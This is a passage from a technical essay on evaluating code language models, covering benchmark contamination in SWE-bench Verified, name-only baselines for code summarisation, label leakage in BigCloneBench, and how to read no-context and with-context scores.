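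The other reason was contamination, which OpenAI first noticed in ordinary runs, where the model had access to the repository. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. For one Django task, the hidden tests require a parameter named edit_only, which the issue text does not specify. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name in version 4.1 or 4.2. This knowledge helped it pass a test that a model without it would probably have failed.

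OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's number, description, fix and tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. In some cases it also wrote the opening words of the model's reply. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each answer revealed, and another checked the strongest cases for leaks from GPT-5's own prompts. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published, one for each model:

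| Model | What the prompt contained | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | A Django task's number and part of its description | The file, the method and the condition added by the fix |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | An Astropy task's number and a summary of the change | The file, the method, a comment and the four lines of code below it |
| Gemini 3 Flash | A Django task's number | Details of the description, and the fix with its line numbers |

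The Gemini example is the most convincing. The model was given only the task's number, which identifies the project as Django but contains nothing about the problem. No other condition provides less context. The model still described a fault in how Django checks usernames and wrote the corrected pattern, and by far the most likely explanation is that it recalled the item.

The other two are weaker than OpenAI suggests. GPT-5.2's prompt included the words "shouldn't make a database query when username is None", which reveal half of the condition. The model added the other half, a check for a missing password, which does suggest memorisation. OpenAI describes the result as the exact fix, but the model put the check too early. The real fix runs it only after looking for the username under other names, such as an email address, so GPT-5.2's version would reject some valid logins.

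The Astropy fix consisted of deleting a comment and some code, which Claude Opus 4.5 quoted accurately. This shows that the model had memorised some of Astropy's code, but it could have done so without seeing the benchmark or the fix, because those lines had been in the project's public source until the fix removed them.

OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence of contamination. The examples are the best results of a search by a model that had access to the answers, so they show that recall happens but not how often.

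OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder cases of contamination there and no complete fix reproduced word for word. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit suggested that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The problems were mostly overly strict or incomplete tests and unclear instructions, so the withdrawal does not reverse the finding about contamination.

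## Code summarisation and clone detection

Removing the code from a summarisation or clone detection prompt leaves only an instruction such as "describe this function" or "do these two do the same thing?", which gives the model nothing to work on. A baseline for these tasks therefore has to keep some of the input. For summaries, the obvious choice is the function's name.

### A summary from the name alone

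Deleting a function's body leaves its name and parameters, and perhaps the path of its file. This is rung 3 of the withholding ladder, and it often gives the summary away. Take validate_email_format again, and suppose its body only checks that a text has exactly one @ sign with something on either side. The programmer's own description, which serves as the reference, is "Check that an email address has a valid format." A simple word-overlap score (F1) is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two sentences:

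| Summary | Basis | Shared words | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the format of an email address. | The name alone | 4 | 8/16 = 0.50 |
| Returns true if the string contains exactly one @ sign with text on both sides. | The body | 0 | 0/24 = 0 |
| Check that a file has a valid header. | A different function | 5 | 10/17 = 0.59 |

Only the second summary required reading the code, and it scores zero. The third describes the wrong function but scores highest, because programmers tend to phrase such descriptions alike. The example is invented, but BLEU, the usual metric for this task, has the same weakness. Although BLEU also counts matching runs of two, three and four words, it still compares only wording. An LLM judge would reject the third summary but would probably give the first high marks, since it means much the same as the reference.

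Writing a summary from a method's name is legitimate. *Developer Reading Behavior While Summarizing Java Methods* (2019) found that human experts also start with the verb in the signature (the line that gives a function's name and parameters), then add details from the body. A high name-only score may mean only that the reference summary stops after the first step. *Icing on the Cake* (2024), a study at the telecoms company Ericsson, sets a higher standard by requiring a good summary to convey more than the method's name, parameters and class name do. One of its examples is a method called `remove` that also does some rebalancing.

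That standard suggests a better scoring method, in which the experimenter marks the facts in each reference summary that the signature doesn't reveal and counts only those. If a name-only summary includes an arbitrary fact of this kind, such as the email function accepting only one company's addresses, the model has probably seen the code before.

### Published name-only scores

*Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2024) includes a name-only condition on CodeXGLUE, a benchmark that pairs functions from GitHub with their programmers' descriptions. The models are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful. The prompts for PaLM 2 and Llama 2 included ten sample items. The table gives scores for the much smaller CodeT5 after training on each version of the code.

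| What the model got | CodeT5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full code | 17.66 | 19.23 | 22.36 | 22.41 |
| Function name scrambled | 14.80 | 18.72 | 20.09 | 21.25 |
| Another function's name | 13.12 | 15.69 | 19.53 | 21.23 |
| Keywords, operators and punctuation deleted | 16.57 | 11.92 | 15.11 | 18.42 |
| Name and parameters only | 15.27 | 11.90 | 14.93 | 18.16 |

The scores are BLEU-4, on a scale from 0 to 100. With no body, Llama 2 70B kept 81% of its score and PaLM 2 kept 62%.

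Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that models often rely more on function names than on the structure of the code. The results for CodeT5 support this, since it lost more from a scrambled name than from a missing body, but the results for the three larger models do not. Llama 2 70B lost 1.2 points without the name and 4.3 without the body, so the body mattered more, and either one could largely make up for the other.

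The scrambled condition also left much of the original text unchanged. In the paper's example, get_vid_from_url becomes hfu_wje_gspn_vsm, but the body still has web address patterns containing "youtube". The scrambling moves each letter one place along the alphabet, which a current model could easily undo.

For each item, Haldar and Hockenmaier also measured what share of the description's tokens appeared in the code. BLEU rose with that share, though less steeply for Llama 2 than for CodeT5. Among items with no shared tokens, half the summaries scored zero. The metric is partly responsible, because even a model that understands a function perfectly can't guess which words its programmer chose to describe it.

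Their second metric, BERTScore, shows why a name-only score should be compared with the score for unrelated text. BERTScore compares words by their representations in a language model, so synonyms earn credit. When they paired descriptions with summaries of unrelated functions, the median was still about 75 out of 100. Llama 2 70B scored 86.95 with the full code and 83.14 with the name alone. Measured from 75, the name alone earned 8.1 of 11.9 points, or roughly two thirds, compared with 96% when measured from zero.

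None of this establishes how much the models remembered. Haldar and Hockenmaier left out GPT-4 partly because its training data probably included the benchmark's snippets, but the models they kept may have seen them too. CodeT5, for instance, was trained on CodeSearchNet, the collection CodeXGLUE comes from. Running the name-only condition on functions written after a model was trained would help, because the model could infer a summary from the name but couldn't recall one. *Not All Tokens Matter* (Afrin, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides 500 Python functions with summaries from recent GitHub repositories, which would suit models trained before that code appeared.

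Afrin and colleagues also trained summarisation models on signatures alone. This maintained quality with 83% fewer tokens in Python but worked poorly in Java. Because they were trained on signatures, these models are comparable to the hypothesis-only classifiers of 2018. Their performance shows how predictable the summaries are from the signatures, which sets a performance floor. Each language needs its own floor because the results differ between Python and Java.

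### Keeping the code and removing the names

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, did the reverse. They left the program's behaviour unchanged and replaced the names of classes, methods and variables in four ways:

- placeholders, such as class1, method1 and var1;
- look-alikes, which are long strings of nearly identical characters;
- terms from another field, such as adrenaline_fd;
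- misleading names, such as compute_max for a function that adds numbers up.

In the first task, summarisation, four models described Python classes from ClassEval, both as a whole and method by method, and solutions to programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o graded the summaries against references on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives each score on the original code and how many points it changed after renaming, with the different renaming methods combined.

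| Model | Whole class: original | Change | Methods: original | Change | Contest code: original | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | −28.6 | 65.9 | −21.3 | 73.4 | −3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | −19.8 | 56.0 | −7.9 | 77.5 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | −15.1 | 55.9 | −6.3 | 87.7 | −5.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | −11.0 | 56.2 | −4.3 | 83.6 | −5.2 |

After the renaming, scores fell by an average of 18.6 points for whole classes, 10.0 for methods and 3.4 for contest code. Contest programmers mostly use names like a and n, so the renaming removed little information. In one ClassEval example, GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game from the original code, but after the renaming it described updates to a grid line by line without naming the game.

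That second description may have been accurate. The word "Minesweeper" was in the names, and any summary that omits it will score lower against a reference that uses it. Combining the renaming techniques also makes the result harder to interpret, because a misleading name gives the model false information, while a placeholder only withholds the true name. GPT-4o also graded its own summaries, which may explain part of its ten-point lead on the original methods.

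The second task was to predict what a program outputs. In principle names shouldn't matter here, since the computer ignores them. Le and colleagues used the most complex programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and ran each five times. These are the average success rates of the same four models on a single attempt:

| Names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 90.4% |
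| Placeholders | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Look-alikes | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Terms from another field | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Misleading | 81.1% | 87.2% |

Le and colleagues argue that familiar names help models retrieve memorised answers, so existing benchmarks reward memorisation. The results suggest a simpler explanation for much of the fall in scores, which is that models may lose track of which variable is which. Look-alike names, which are the hardest to tell apart, lowered scores the most on both sets. Misleading names hide the originals just as completely, but they lowered the LiveCodeBench score by only 3.2 points. The ClassEval differences are also small for a set of 37 programs, where each program accounts for 2.7 points.

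Their better evidence of memorisation comes from a separate check, in which they gave the programs new inputs that should produce new outputs and counted how often a model answered with the old output from the dataset. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did so 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike names and twice with misleading names. The counts for Llama 4 Maverick were 9, 5 and 3. Repeating an old answer to a new question is hard to explain without recall of the specific item, and the names apparently helped to trigger it. But recall seems to have added little to GPT-4o's ordinary score, since misleading names removed most of the old answers while lowering its success rate on the original inputs only from 82.9% to 82.3%.

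Le and colleagues released the renamed classes as ClassEval-Obf, a benchmark for output prediction that includes all four kinds of renaming. Averaged over the four, the models' scores were 2 to 7 points lower than on the original classes. The largest single drop was DeepSeek V3's, from 90.0% to 69.3% with look-alike names.

A drop in score on ClassEval-Obf measures how much a model relies on names, but it can't alone show that the model had seen the classes before, because informative names also help with new code. A model that had memorised a class might also recognise it from its structure, so its score wouldn't drop. To separate memorisation from reliance on names, an experimenter could apply the same renaming to classes written after the model's training cutoff. If scores fell by, say, 19 points on the old classes and 18 on the new ones, memorisation would explain very little of the drop.

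### What counts as a clone

Researchers usually distinguish four types of clone. The examples here are variants of a function that adds up a list of prices:

| Type | What may differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layout and comments | The same function with a comment added |
| 2 | Also names and fixed values | "price" becomes "cost" throughout |
| 3 | Also some statements | The copy skips negative prices |
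| 4 | The whole implementation | One version uses a loop and the other a built-in sum function |

Semantic clones are Type 4 clones and the Type 3 clones with the least in common. *Can Neural Clone Detection Generalize to Unseen Functionalities* (2022) gives the example of quick sort and heap sort, which both sort a list but by quite different steps.

### Withholding both fragments

If the prompt contains neither code fragment, every item in a clone detection benchmark is the same question. A model can refuse, answer at random, or always answer "yes" or always "no", and the score then depends only on how many pairs are clones.

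Take 1,000 pairs of which 137 are clones, the proportion in one widely used version of BigCloneBench, a large Java benchmark. Answering "no" every time is right for 863 pairs, an accuracy of 86.3%. It finds no clones, so its F1 is zero. For clone detection, F1 combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of clones found). Answering "yes" every time has a precision of 0.137 and a recall of 1, so:

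F1 = 2 × 0.137 × 1/(0.137 + 1) ≈ 0.24

If a share π of the pairs are clones, answering "yes" to every pair gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). This is the highest expected F1 for a model with no information about the pairs, because answering "yes" at random to only some of them lowers recall without improving precision.

| Set of pairs | Clones | Accuracy, always "no" | Accuracy, always "yes" | F1, always "yes" |
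|---|---|---|---|---|
| OJClone (student programs in C) | 6.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% | 0.13 |
| BigCloneBench, common version | 13.7% | 86.3% | 13.7% | 0.24 |
| A balanced set | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.67 |
| BigCloneBench, tagged pairs only | 96% | 4% | 96% | 0.98 |

The last row counts only the pairs that BigCloneBench's builders tagged, roughly six million true and 260,000 false. An F1 of 0.90 would be impressive on the common version, but on the tagged pairs it would be worse than always answering "yes". So a bare no-context run measures the model's preference for "yes" or "no" and the class balance, which anyone can calculate from the labels alone.

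### How names leak the answer in BigCloneBench

There appears to be no published run of a large language model on clone detection with the code withheld. The nearest thing is a small trained model in Yu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing and Improving an Evaluation Dataset for Detecting Semantic Code Clones*. It receives the set of names in each fragment, plus labels for the kinds of statement present, such as "for" loops. It doesn't know the order of anything or how the parts connect. The comparison is with three detectors that use the structure of the code, one of which works only on Java:

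| Detector | F1 on BigCloneBench | F1 on OJClone |
|---|---|---|
| ASTNN | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| TBCCD | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| FA | 0.96 | Java only |
| Names and statement labels | 0.93 | 0.70 |

The simple model ties with ASTNN on BigCloneBench because of how the benchmark's builders found clones. They chose ten common functions, such as copying a file or logging in to a server, and searched a large collection of Java code using keywords and typical code patterns. Fragments that do the same job therefore tend to share names. Yu and colleagues compared the 20 most frequent names for each function and found that the average overlap between functions was only 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.469 for OJClone, because students call their variables i and j whatever the problem.

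BigCloneBench places more than 98% of its clone pairs in the hardest category, but its difficulty ratings don't account for shared names. They are based on similarity measured after every name is replaced with the same word, so two fragments full of FileInputStream and FileOutputStream can count as very different.

Yu and colleagues' simple model scores 0.70 on OJClone, which they describe as a failure. That is much lower than the real detectors' scores, but far above the 0.13 from always answering "yes". Names and statement types are therefore quite informative even in student code, at least for a model trained on solutions to the same 15 problems.

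BigCloneBench's training and test sets overlap in the same way. Yu and colleagues, following earlier work, split the code fragments at random, so no fragment is in both sets but all ten functions probably are. A detector can learn to recognise ten topics and answer "yes" when two fragments share one, without comparing what the fragments do. Holding some functions out of training would prevent this.

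Most of the "no" labels are also doubtful. The common version has 9,134 fragments, which form 41.7 million pairs, and about 36 million of these are labelled non-clones. The builders tagged only 260,000 false pairs, so more than 99% of the "no" labels must rest on an assumption, presumably that fragments from different functions can't be clones. That may usually be true, but some fragments do several things, and a detector that correctly spots shared behaviour in such a pair is marked wrong.

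Yu and colleagues' repaired version, AbsBigCloneBench, replaces many of the type, variable and method names with neutral ones but keeps the original labels. The simple model no longer works on it, while the structural detectors still do well when trained on it. Detectors trained on the original BigCloneBench do badly on the repaired version, which suggests they had also learned to rely on names.

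### Three variants worth running

The following design for language models is a proposal. Each variant leaves a different part of the benchmark item in the prompt and has its own floor score.

| Variant | What the model gets | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | The names and parameters of both functions | The score of a simple rule that compares the names |
| One fragment | One function in full, nothing of the other | The best guess from how often such functions have clones in the set |
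| Identifiers only | The benchmark's name and the numbers of the two fragments | The best constant answer, or any pattern in the numbering |

A **names-only** prompt might read: "One Java method is copyFile(File src, File dest). Another is copy(String from, String to). Do they do the same thing? Answer yes or no." Most models would probably do well on BigCloneBench, for the reasons above. A simple rule, such as answering "yes" when the names share a word, shows how much of that success needs no model. Any accuracy above the rule's could come from general programming knowledge or memory of the functions. This variant is of little use for OJClone, since students often put a whole C program in a function called main.

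Showing the model only one fragment of each pair is the closest match to the hypothesis-only test in natural language inference. On OJClone, each of the 15 problems has 500 solutions, so every fragment has a clone in 499 of its 7,499 possible pairs, and seeing one fragment doesn't help to predict the label. It can help on BigCloneBench, where some of the ten functions evidently have more fragments than others (equal numbers would give about 10% clones, not 13.7%). Suppose a quarter of the fragments copy files. Answering "yes" whenever the visible fragment copies a file would give a precision of 0.25, a recall of 0.46 and an F1 of 0.32, compared with an F1 of 0.24 for always answering "yes". The experimenter should calculate this baseline from the actual group sizes.

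**Identifiers only.** Yu and colleagues print a pair of file-copying fragments with the numbers 21,754,660 and 23,677,114. If a model could classify many such pairs as clones or non-clones from their numbers alone, it would almost certainly have memorised a list of the labels. Memorising the Java code wouldn't be enough, because the label describes a relation between two fragments from different projects. The experimenter should first check whether a simple classifier can predict the labels from the numbers, in case neighbouring numbers tend to belong to the same function. As with any test at rung 1, failure would be weak evidence that the model hadn't seen the labels.

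For all three, a balanced sample makes the scores easier to interpret. With equal numbers of clones and non-clones, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, and the usual correction for guessing applies. The non-clones should come from the 260,000 tagged pairs, which avoids the untested "no" labels. The experimenter should then run the same pairs with the full code, first with the original names and then with neutral ones. Suppose a model scored 80% from names only, 85% with the full code and 60% with neutral names. The context gain of 5 points would suggest that it barely needed the code, and the third score would show that it struggled to compare the fragments without their original names.

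## What a high or low no-context score does and does not show

In their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues interpret no-context runs in the usual way. They label the closed-book condition "Memorization / prior knowledge", flag questions with high closed-book scores as possibly contaminated, and call the gain from adding the code the "genuine contribution of code reading". Each of these inferences is sound in some conditions and wrong in others. The same is true of the further inferences that a low score rules out memorisation and that the model with the smaller gain understands less.

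### "A high score means memorisation"

A high no-context score suggests memorisation when the answers are arbitrary, as with pytest's reversal of its exceptions. A model that reports such a detail without being shown the code has very probably seen the code or a description of it before.

The inference fails when a model can reach the answer by another route. These examples concern an invented library for downloading files:

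| Other route | Question and answer | What would point to recall |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | What happens when a download fails? The library tries again, waiting longer each time. | The model gives the actual first wait, 0.7 seconds |
| A name in the question | What does resume_partial_download do? It continues an interrupted download. | The model adds that the function first discards the last 3,000 bytes |
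| Guessable options | Why does the library store checksums? Only one of the four options makes sense. | The model still picks the right option when all four are equally plausible |
| A lenient judge | How does the library handle proxies? A vague reply about "reading the settings" gets half marks. | The model names the oddly titled setting that the library checks first |

A detail is arbitrary if the library's programmers could just as well have chosen many others. The experimenter can check this by asking several other programmers, or a model trained before the library existed, to guess the detail. If one guess in 20 is right, a single match only suggests memorisation, but guessing two unrelated details of this kind correctly by luck would happen about once in 400 attempts.

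A model can sometimes guess details that look arbitrary. In one SWE-bench Verified task, a user asks for pylint, a code checker, to take account of type hints in its diagrams. The hidden tests require a function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentions. A model might produce this name without recalling it, because "annotation" is Python's own word for a type hint and "get" is a common prefix. OpenAI accepts that some models might come up with the idea unaided.

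How strongly a match suggests memorisation also depends on the prompt. The Django fix that Gemini 3 Flash reproduced from a task number changes the end of a search pattern from `$` to `\Z`. If the prompt had included the issue's title, which is about trailing newlines in usernames, the match would have been weak evidence, because many Python programmers know how those two symbols differ.

When a model correctly gives an arbitrary detail without context, this usually shows only that it knows the repository. Evidence that it recalls the benchmark item has to come from something that exists only in the benchmark, such as the wording of a question or a mistake in a reference answer. A model that repeats the mistake has probably seen the answer, unless that model or a closely related one wrote it.

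These routes and memory can together produce high no-context scores on image benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy, on average, when given the questions from six benchmarks without the images. They point to clues in the wording, general knowledge, hidden patterns in the datasets and leaked test items, but the scores do not separate these causes.

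### "A low score means no memorisation"

A model's failure to describe a function without context doesn't necessarily show that it never learned the function, since models often fail to recall general facts they have learned. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the article up to the point where the fact appears, and had it continue the text or answer a question about the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 supplied 95–98% of the facts this way. Without the article, and with reasoning switched off, these models failed to recall 25–33% of the facts.

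Part of the gap comes from how "stored" and "recalled" were defined. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded at either task with the article, but it counted as recalled only if the model could answer all four versions of a question, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject.

Two of the findings may also apply to code. Leading models had stored obscure facts almost as often as popular ones but were much worse at recalling them, so a low score on a little-known repository is weak evidence that the model never trained on it. Models also struggled with the reverse questions, although they recognised the answers just as well when given options. "Where does the library call this function?" is a reverse question for a model that learned the code from the callers. That may be another reason why "where" questions had the lowest closed-book scores in *Code-QA-Bench*.

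A very small cue can be enough for a model to recall an answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on answers of two or more tokens, while a random first token made them less accurate. The cue helped partly because the start of an answer rules out most alternatives. But the models could also reach most of the corrected answers by reasoning without the cue, which suggests that they had stored those answers.

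In code, a function's signature and first line could cue a model to recall the rest. A model that fails a question about the function without context may then answer it from memory once it opens the file. This cued recall raises the with-context score but not the no-context score, so the context gain includes some of the memorisation that the control should have removed.

It is hard to tell how often this happens. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, gave StarCoder2, an open code model, the start of a Java snippet and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. They tested 1,000 snippets from its training data and, for a separate experiment, snippets from other Java files. Those files came from a collection whose builders had removed near copies of the training data. Every snippet occurs more than three times in its own collection.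 The table gives exact matches for the largest version of the model; the 41.4% is the difference between two published figures.

| Source of the snippets | 100 tokens supplied | 250 tokens supplied |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training data | 45.5% | 54.9% |
| Other Java files | 30.0% | 41.4% |

Salerno and colleagues conclude that a longer opening leads the model to reproduce more memorised code. The second row makes this doubtful, because matches rose at least as much for files the model had supposedly never seen. Some of that text may have been in the training data despite the filter, and some is predictable without being memorised. In the first set, the model completed 76% of the licence notices but only 35% of the snippets of program logic. The gap of about 14 points between the rows is better evidence that the model memorised some code, though the two sets contain different mixtures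 of material.

*Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023) compared the output of CodeParrot, a small Python model, with no prompt and with function definitions as prompts. An output counted as memorised if at least six lines matched the training data. In samples of 381 memorised outputs, the prompts raised the number containing method calls from 25 to 60, and the number containing exception handling from 9 to 32. The prompts therefore affected which kinds of memorised code the model produced. The comparison doesn't show whether they increased the amount overall, since both samples contained only memorised outputs.

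GPT-5.2's recall of the edit_only parameter may be a more recent case. Its reasoning also mentions that the code is a 2022 development version of Django 4.1, which the model could have learned from the repository. OpenAI does not report whether the model could name the parameter without seeing the repository.

A direct test would ask a model the same questions first without code and then with the opening lines of the relevant function, and repeat both steps on functions written after the model's training cutoff. No study of this kind appears to have been published for code.

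Extra text can also suppress recall. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* tested three small models on 50,000 passages of web text. Putting another document before a passage's original opening suppressed more memorised continuations than it newly elicited, and nearly all the changes were borderline cases. A with-context prompt for code contains the original file and much other material, so it could increase or reduce recall overall.

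Refusals and cautious prompts also hide memorised material, as the announced removal of images did for GPT-5.1. A model's settings can hide it too. Calderon and colleagues found that turning on reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models couldn't recall directly. Further training can also hide memorised material. After Salerno and colleagues trained StarCoder2 on 20,000 more Java files, its matches on the original training snippets fell from 45.5% to 15.5%. Matches rose to 23.5% with the longer opening, so some of the code that seemed lost may still have been stored in the model.

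### "The gain measures understanding"

The two conditions differ only in whether the model sees the code, so any real gain must come from the code. But a model can use code without working out what it does.

In the xarray question, for example, a model can copy the type signatures and find the function's callers with a keyword search. Only explaining how the function treats different paths requires following its logic.

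Specificity scores also reward looking things up. When they could search the repository, all four models in *Code-QA-Bench* averaged at least 4.78 out of 5 for naming specifics such as files and functions. Zhang and colleagues reasonably regard such references as the main evidence that an agent navigated the code, but finding a function is only the first step towards understanding it.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) hid a short function among 20 to 80 unrelated ones and asked models either to repeat it word for word or to predict its output. The leading models in the study (GPT-4.1 and five open models, all since overtaken) repeated the function with over 95% accuracy wherever it appeared in the prompt. Predicting outputs was much harder. On CRUXEval, a benchmark of 800 short Python functions, the median loss of accuracy was 53% as the function moved towards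 the middle of a long prompt.

Many CRUXEval functions do familiar things, so a model can sometimes guess the output from the general pattern. Štorek and colleagues therefore wrote SemTrace, whose functions add and subtract arbitrary numbers. One returns [x − 43, x + 88, x − 65, x − 74], which for x = 81 is [38, 169, 16, 7]. When the prompt contained no other functions, median accuracy was 86%, well above the models' scores on CRUXEval. When the function was in the middle of a long prompt, the median loss of accuracy reached 93%.

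GPT-4.1 was an exception, scoring almost 100% on SemTrace wherever the function was. Its accuracy depended on the function's position only when the numbers had four or more digits. Štorek and colleagues think it had memorised the simpler sums and only needed to look up the numbers. If so, even a task designed to require understanding can become mostly a retrieval task for a better model.

Štorek and colleagues also deleted lines from the CRUXEval functions. After a single deletion, running the functions in Python gave the right output 76 percentage points less often. With half the lines gone, the models lost only 44% of their accuracy at predicting inputs and 60% at predicting outputs. They infer that the models were using patterns learned in training instead of the code. Python is too strict a standard, though, because it runs only the lines that remain, while a programmer could often work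 out what a missing last line should be. The result does show that a correct answer is poor evidence that a model followed every step.

The answer format also matters. Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, took Python questions from *LongCodeBench* and added others about Java and COBOL. Every prompt contained code. Models answered each question both with four shuffled options and without options, and an LLM judge marked the replies given without options.

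| Model | Code | Prompt length (tokens) | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Python | 32,000 | 80.5% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Java | 32,000 | 77.2% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o | Java | 32,000 | 81.6% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | COBOL (Medicare pricing) | 32,000 | 98.4% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | COBOL (Medicare pricing) | 512,000 | 94.0% | 32.0% |

Maharaj and colleagues conclude that models match the options against the code and often can't work out the answer themselves. Lucky guesses do not explain the drop, since Claude's 80.5% on Python is still 74% after a correction for guessing. But options also show what kind of answer the question wants, and a judge may reject a correct reply that makes a different point from the reference. Running both formats without the code would help, because options that are easy to eliminate would raise the no-context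 score too. (They also report that shuffling the options lowers scores, but they publish no scores for the original order.)

A no-context run is particularly necessary for the Java results because the code comes from four famous projects, including Kafka and Elasticsearch. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 71.9% of the open questions correctly with 32,000 tokens of code and 69.3% with about a million. Maharaj and colleagues see the smaller effect of removing the answer options in Java as a sign of improved reasoning. But we would also expect similar scores at both lengths if the model could answer many of the questions without any code.

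The gain from adding context can also understate how well a model understands code. On open COBOL questions with 64,000-token prompts, the small model Granite-4-8B scored 62.2% when the relevant snippet was at the end and 15.6% when it was at the start, although the same information was available both times.

### "A smaller gain means less understanding"

If two models have the same no-context score, the one with the larger gain did get more out of the code. The comparison breaks down when one of them starts with more knowledge. Here are two invented models with 100 questions each:

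| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the code | 80 | 80 |
| Correct without the code | 60 | 20 |
| Context gain | 20 | 60 |
| Share of the remaining room | 50% | 75% |

These results fit two different explanations. Perhaps both models can work out the same 80 answers by reading the code, and X also remembers 60 of them. Each would then get about 80 on equally hard questions about unfamiliar code. Alternatively, X may have relied on memory for its 60 and worked out only 20 of the other 40 from the code, while Y worked out 60 of its other 80. On unfamiliar code, X would then get about 50 and Y about 75.

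Dividing by the remaining room assumes the second account, so it doesn't help to choose between the accounts. The same question is open for Claude and DeepSeek, which tied when given the code in *Code-QA-Bench*. Testing both models on unfamiliar code would answer it.

### Can ignore the code, or does ignore it?

In a similar debate about natural language inference, some researchers took the success of hypothesis-only classifiers to mean that models trained on full items learn to ignore the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this by taking items that a simple model or one with partial input had got right and rewriting the context so that the correct label changed. For instance, the claim that a girl is riding her ox in a desert contradicts a premise set in a green field, but follows from one in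 which the ox carries her through the Sahara.

A model that relied on the claim alone would keep its old answer and be wrong. Srikanth and Rudinger tested RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on full items, on 600 edited items. It was right 75–90% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of change, but only 42% of the time when the label changed from neutral to entailed. They call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", because a high score shows that a model could be ignoring the context but not that it is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies models that diagnose the errors of AI agents, likewise separates the existence of a cue from its use. It moves the cue and leaves the error where it was, so only the cue can explain a changed answer.

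Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, tested more models on ten datasets and got more mixed results. They replaced each item's context with one from another item and counted how often the model changed its answer. How much models relied on one part of the input depended mainly on the data. As worked examples were added to GPT-3's prompt, its accuracy rose, but it changed its answer less often when the context was replaced.

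Elazar and colleagues also explain that the results of deleting the context are ambiguous, because a model trained on complete items may behave oddly when half of one is missing. This matters less for a chatbot asked about pytest, since people often ask such questions without attaching code. A bigger problem is that a model can reach the same correct answer by reading pytest's code or by remembering it, so matching answers with and without the code can't show whether the model read the code it was given. *Mirage Probes* (2026), on image models, accordingly treats such comparisons only as a proxy for whether a model used the image it received.

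The equivalent of Srikanth and Rudinger's test for code is to change what the program does, since renaming its variables would leave the correct answer the same. An experimenter could edit FixtureDef.finish() so that it no longer reverses the exceptions, remove any documentation of the old order, and ask the original question again. If the model reports the new order, it has used the code, even if it also did well without it. A model that still reports a reversal is probably relying on memory. A large model may not match RoBERTa's success, because its memory of a famous function may be harder to override than a habit learned from a dataset.

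A benchmark can produce low no-context scores and still be solvable without understanding. For *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a dataset with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Neither word alone predicted the label, but the pair did, so A with B always meant entailment and A with F always meant contradiction. A model could do no better than chance from one sentence, but could score 100% from both without understanding either.

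They found a milder case in real data. Giving a hypothesis-only classifier just the last noun of the premise raised its accuracy on SNLI from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had been getting wrong. In one of these items, the word "camera" helped the classifier label "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction. In the most similar training items, children were mostly smiling at cameras.

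Code benchmarks can contain patterns of this kind. Suppose that in every multiple-choice question, only the correct option mentions a function in the supplied file. Models would score at chance without the file, because all four options look equally good, but a keyword search would find the answer once the file is supplied. The flaw would not show up in the no-context run, and the context gain would be large. A simple program that picks the option with the most words in common with the code would expose it. The shared names in BigCloneBench are a similar weakness.

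### When a high score is no fault

A model that already knows Django can give Django developers quick answers without a long search. A benchmark meant to measure how useful a model is to these developers should reward that knowledge, so a high no-context score is not a flaw in this case. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept well-known projects in their benchmark and tried to measure the effect of memory instead of avoiding it.

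A high no-context score is a problem only when the benchmark claims to measure code reading. Even for a popular library, a model can't rely on memory when the code has changed. A model that remembers an older version of Django may confidently describe behaviour that the developer's copy no longer has.

### Score patterns and what to test next

| Pattern | Candidate explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
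| High without the code, small gain | Memory; conventions; cues in the item; a lenient judge | Look for arbitrary details in the replies, and run similar questions on code newer than the training cutoff |
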